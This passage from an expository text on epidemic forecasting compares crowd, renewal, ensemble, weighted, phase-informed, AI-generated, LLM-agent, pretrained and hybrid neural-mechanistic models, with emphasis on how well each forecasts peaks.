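Statistical methods can use past seasons too, and combining them with mechanistic models may do better than either kind alone. *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness* (Kandula, Yamana and colleagues, 2018) compared a mechanistic method, an average of two statistical methods, and a combination of eight models of both kinds for the 2016–17 US season. The combination was the most accurate overall. Temporary reporting errors made all three considerably less accurate.

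*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones when teams forecast doctor visits for flu-like illness, but there was no consistent difference in the more recent seasons, when teams forecast hospitalizations. CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate, which suggests that experience matters too. These rankings cover whole seasons, so they don't show which type of model was best at the peak.

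Much of this success depends on conditions that don't hold for a new pathogen. Influenza in temperate countries peaks within the same few months each year, so a forecaster who ignored the current counts would seldom be off by more than about two months. Early COVID-19 waves in the United States, by contrast, peaked in both summer and winter. Past flu seasons also show roughly how large the susceptible share is in autumn and how steep a normal wave gets, which narrows the range of models worth running. Flu seasons usually end without a lockdown, so a government decision is less likely to change the curve partway through. Weekly updating does carry over to new pathogens, as in the six-week Ebola forecasts described earlier.

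### People against a renewal model

People can use news that a model has no input for. Between October 2020 and March 2021, a small crowd of researchers and volunteers, mostly from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, made forecasts by hand for the German and Polish hub. Each participant looked at past counts in a web application and chose a median and a width for the forecast. The organisers averaged these forecasts. They also submitted unadjusted forecasts from EpiNow2, the renewal-equation program, with $R_t$ held constant.

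For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's WIS was 11% lower than that of an ensemble of the hub's other models. The renewal model's WIS was 40% higher than the ensemble's, largely because of a few very big misses.

The crowd, the ensemble and the renewal model all failed to forecast the change in Germany's trend in November and overshot. The renewal model overshot most because it extrapolated the exponential growth. The crowd then adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. Participants in the crowd forecast may have known about that month's partial lockdown and new testing rules. The crowd also adapted fastest in Poland, so the human advantage at these turning points was faster correction rather than earlier warning.

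The renewal model used daily data. Its January forecasts for Germany were first much too low and then much too high, probably in part because reporting was irregular around Christmas.

The crowd was also overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained 55% of case counts two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The crowd was small, with a median of six people per forecast, and only two people took part every week, both from the team running the study. For deaths, the crowd did worse than the ensemble, perhaps because the delay between cases and deaths is easier to calculate than to estimate by intuition.

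The FluSight ensemble was clearly more accurate than the pooled judgement of traders on the prediction market Polymarket at forecasting cumulative US flu hospitalizations in 2025 and 2026, even though the traders had money at stake.

Adding both the crowd forecast and the renewal model to the ensemble lowered its WIS for cases by 10% two weeks ahead. Adding only the renewal model made the ensemble slightly worse three and four weeks ahead, but including it alongside the crowd forecast did no harm up to three weeks ahead. The renewal model had captured the periods of exponential growth slightly better than the others, so a model with a poor average score can still add information that the others lack.

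### The median ensemble

The simplest way forecast hubs combine models is to take the median of their forecasts. Each team submits its forecast as a set of quantiles, such as the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles. The 97.5% quantile, for example, is the number that the team gives the case count a 97.5% chance of not exceeding. The hub takes the median of all the teams' 2.5% quantiles, then of their 50% quantiles, and so on.

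Suppose the department has five forecasts for week 10, made at the end of week 8. The baseline gives 8,100 cases. ARIMA(1,1,0) with a coefficient of 0.5 gives about 10,400 on raw counts and 11,500 on logs. A renewal model with constant $R_t$ gives 20,000, and a random walk that repeats the last week's growth gives 20,400. The mean of the five forecasts is about 14,100. The median is 11,500, which is much closer to the 12,000 cases that occur.

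The median is robust to a minority of overshooting models, but not to a majority. If two more teams submit forecasts from renewal models that also give 20,000, the median rises to 20,000. This can easily happen near a peak, because many teams use similar methods on the same counts.

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* argues that forecasters should therefore value independence as well as accuracy. A standard formula shows why. If $n$ models have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $c$, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of

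$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}.$$

Averaging ten models cuts the typical error by 68% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by about 2% if the errors have a correlation of 0.95. Many pairs of US case models had correlations above 0.95.

Combining intervals quantile by quantile has another drawback at a possible peak. Suppose one model predicts that cases have peaked, with an interval of 10,000 to 12,000, and another predicts continued growth, with an interval of 18,000 to 22,000. Averaging the limits gives 14,000 to 17,000, a range that is unlikely under either forecast. Averaging the *probabilities* instead gives each original range half of the combined probability. This is less convenient to publish, but it shows readers that two quite different outcomes are possible.

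### Weights from a rising curve

Giving more weight to models with better recent scores helped in one FluSight season while admissions were rising, as described earlier, but it causes problems later in the wave.

The next table shows the one-week-ahead forecast errors of two models in the SIR example. One assumes that last week's growth will continue. The other is ARIMA(1,1,0) on logs with a coefficient of 0.5, which halves the growth rate.

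| Week being forecast | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | +3% | +4% | +6% | +11% | +18% | +22% |
| Growth rate halves | −27% | −26% | −22% | −17% | −6% | +5% |

At the end of week 8, the average error over the last four weeks is 6% for the first model and 23% for the second. Weighting the models in inverse proportion to these errors gives the first model 79% of the weight. The first model forecasts 20,400 cases for week 10 and the second forecasts 11,500, so the weighted forecast is about 18,600. Equal weights would give 15,900. The actual number is 12,000.

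Both forecasts are too high, but weighting by past accuracy has made the error much bigger. The weights come from weeks when cases were nearly doubling and the growth model forecast well. They become roughly equal only at the end of week 10, after cases have peaked. A shorter scoring period would shift the weights sooner, but they would then depend on one or two noisy counts.

In *Phase-Informed Bayesian Ensemble Models Improve Performance of COVID-19 Forecasts*, Adiga, Kaur and colleagues examined the ensemble that the University of Virginia had been running for US counties. It combined three autoregressive models, a Kalman filter, a neural network and an SEIR model. As the Delta wave began in the summer of 2021, the SEIR model captured the rapid rise. In the following weeks it overestimated the growth, but it still had a high weight because of its earlier success, which made the combined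 forecast less accurate.

The Virginia system used Bayesian model averaging. For each outcome $y$, the combined forecast is a weighted mixture of normal distributions around the individual forecasts $f_k$:

$$p(y) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{N}(y;\, f_k,\, \sigma_k^2).$$

The program starts with a guess at the weights. For each past week, it divides one unit of credit among the models in proportion to each model's current weight times the probability it assigned to the observed count. Each model's new weight is its average credit over all the weeks. The program also re-estimates each model's spread $\sigma_k$ from its errors, and repeats these steps until the weights converge. The result depends on which past weeks it uses, and the original system used only the most recent ones.

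### Weights by phase

Adiga and colleagues changed which weeks are used to set the weights. Their version fits a series of straight segments to the case counts and classifies each segment as a surge if cases rose by at least 10% from its start to its end, a decline if they fell by at least 10%, and a plateau otherwise. During a surge, it calculates the weights from the forecasts made in all earlier surges, however long ago.

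This should help with overshooting, because earlier surges include their own late weeks, when the SEIR model's forecasts were already too high. It is like scoring the growth model in the table above on weeks 5 to 10 of a previous wave instead of weeks 5 to 8 of this one. But a first wave has no earlier surge to learn from. The method also has no category for a peak, so it counts the last weeks before cases fall as part of a surge, and may count the first weeks afterwards the same way until the program detects a new segment.

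The results are encouraging for surges. In forecasts four weeks ahead, the phase-informed version had a median rank of 4 among nine models in the Delta surge and 1 among six in the Omicron surge. Over all 80 forecast weeks, it ranked around sixth or seventh, about the same as the original system, and its typical absolute error was comparable or only slightly smaller. Each surge period lasted one month, so the surge ranks are based on only a few weekly forecasts. Adiga and colleagues also ran the new version retrospectively, while the hub's models had forecast in real time.

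The evidence for the peak itself is much thinner. It consists of plots for two counties, Virginia Beach and Miami-Dade, in which the original system overshoots and the new one follows the turn fairly well. Adiga and colleagues judged these plots by eye and did not score peaks separately.

Complicated weights haven't had a clear advantage elsewhere either. Karami and colleagues, for example, got mixed results with an adaptive ensemble. Until the department has seen several waves peak, an unweighted median of substantially different models is probably the safer choice.

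### Forecasting programs written by AI

Another way to get a diverse set of models is to have AI write them. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, a language model writes a forecasting program, and the system runs it on past data and scores the result. A tree search then selects which programs the language model revises next, giving promising ones more attempts. But nine of the generated COVID-19 models scored worse than the hub's baseline.

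Leakage from revised data undermined the original test, but the follow-up took place in real time. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) combined AI-written models for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) during the 2025–26 US season. The combination consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles, and Bracher and Funk note that it topped the leader board for all three diseases. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists it as a contributing model under the name Google_SAI-FluEns.

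This is much stronger evidence than the retrospective test that a largely automated system can compete with the combined work of many expert teams. The system also worked for RSV, where it had little data to learn from, although RSV is a familiar seasonal disease and so easier to forecast than a new pathogen.

Martinson and colleagues found that minimizing errors on the log scale kept the search from improving the score without improving the forecasts.

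The main results cover a whole season of hospital forecasts and don't separate out the weeks around the peak. They therefore don't show whether the AI-written models predicted the decline in time or gained their advantage in other weeks.

### Agents that learn from their errors

A language model can also make the forecast itself. In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that predicts the trend in COVID-19 hospitalizations in each US state as one of five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. Its inputs include recent counts, vaccination levels, and text about policies and variants.

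The agent's language model stays fixed after its initial training. Once an outcome is known, the system stores the case with a one-sentence note on what went wrong or right, and it occasionally condenses recurring notes into rules. It retrieves the most relevant notes and rules for each new forecast. If a new variant takes over or errors become unusually large, the system gives older stored cases less weight.

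In June 2022, for example, hospitalizations in Florida had been mostly stable for five weeks as the BA.5 variant spread. Without its memory, the language model predicted that they would stay stable. With notes in memory on earlier variants and on neighbouring Georgia, it correctly predicted a moderate increase.

Over 81 weeks from June 2021 to December 2022, the agent chose the right category 63% of the time, compared with 56% for the same model without updates. After a new variant took over, its accuracy returned to normal in two weeks instead of five. "Normal" here means the method's own later average under the new variant, so a method can recover quickly and still be inaccurate.

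The comparison with the US hub's ensemble, at 33%, is less informative because the ensemble predicted numbers, which Lu and colleagues later converted into categories. The agent also ran on Qwen3-14B, a language model released years after these waves, so its training text may well have described them. This is less of a concern for the comparison with the fixed version, which used the same language model.

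The main limitation for forecasting a peak is that Lu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the weeks around peaks. They give recovery times around the dates when new variants appeared, and a new variant usually starts a wave. Predicting a moderate decrease could be very useful to a health department at the right moment, but it wouldn't tell the department how many cases to prepare for.

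### Pretrained time-series models

Pretrained time-series models learn from large collections of series from many fields and can forecast a new series with no further training, so they should suit a department with few counts. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, with 13 other methods on 40 epidemic data sets, 21 of them for COVID-19. The two pretrained models had the lowest typical errors at every horizon, and their lead was clearest in the longest forecasts (30 days for daily data).

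Their advantage was less consistent for short series with many zeros, which are more like the data from the start of a new outbreak. Simpler machine-learning methods sometimes did better on these series and on the more irregular outbreaks of mosquito-borne diseases.

A naive forecast that repeats the last value had the largest typical error of all 15 methods. In the US hub, the baseline beat most teams, but that test was quite different. Here, nearly half of the data sets are daily, so the naive forecast often repeats a weekend dip, and the scores did not account for prediction intervals. The comparison included no SIR, ARIMA or growth-curve models. Both pretrained models are newer than all the epidemics in the test, so their training data could have included some of the same series.

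The main results are averages over each test period, regardless of which part of a wave it covered. They don't show how well a pretrained model forecasts a peak, because its lead could come from quiet weeks.

### Neural networks with a transmission model inside

Hybrid models combine a neural network, which is meant to learn how transmission changes, with equations for how infection spreads, which are meant to keep the forecast plausible. Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, show that this often goes wrong. One kind of network matched the first 20% of a simulated SIR epidemic almost exactly but failed to forecast the rest. Penalizing departures from the SIR equations fixed this. But when immunity waned and only the number of infectious people was known, the penalty was too weak to recover the true epidemic,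 which is the same identifiability problem as before.

Their own model, EpiNode, splits the past series into a trend, a seasonal cycle and short-term noise. It extends the trend and seasonal cycle into the future and uses them to vary the transmission, recovery and immunity-loss rates of a compartment model.

Su and colleagues report errors in the timing of the peak, which few studies do. On weekly data for flu-like illness in one US region, EpiNode's average error was zero weeks, with a standard deviation of 0.7. ARIMA and four neural models all put the peak 28 weeks too late. Since their errors were identical, these five models' forecasts probably kept rising, or barely changed, until the end of the test period, and so had no real peak.

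EpiNode's result is limited evidence of its accuracy because the test covered only one peak. The standard deviation measures variation across repeated training runs on the same data, not across seasons. The forecast also uses a seasonal cycle based on the timing of past flu seasons, which wouldn't help with a new pathogen.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EPI-SST*, deal more directly with the overshoot of renewal models. Instead of holding the reproduction number constant, a neural network adjusts it at every step of the forecast:

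$$\ln R_h = \ln R_{h-1} + \Delta_h,$$

where $h$ is the number of steps ahead and $\Delta_h$ is a correction with a fixed maximum size. The model also keeps $R_h$ within set limits. The forecast can therefore slow and turn down while counts are still rising, provided that the network has learned from other places or earlier waves when to expect it.

To test whether the changes in $R_h$ mattered, Chen and colleagues replaced each path with a constant equal to its average. For COVID-19 hospital admissions, this raised the error by 31% two steps ahead and 19% four steps ahead. Six steps ahead, the constant was about as accurate as the original path.

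EPI-SST also forecast the 2019–20 US influenza season three weeks ahead, through its rise, its fall and the arrival of COVID-19. In the main run, its error score for the whole forecast distribution was 17% lower than the best competing model's, but its point error was only 3% lower, so the gain came mostly from better intervals. The competitors were other neural models, so the test doesn't show whether EPI-SST would beat a well-run renewal program such as EpiNow2. The scores average all 33 weekly forecasts and don't isolate those made just before the peak.
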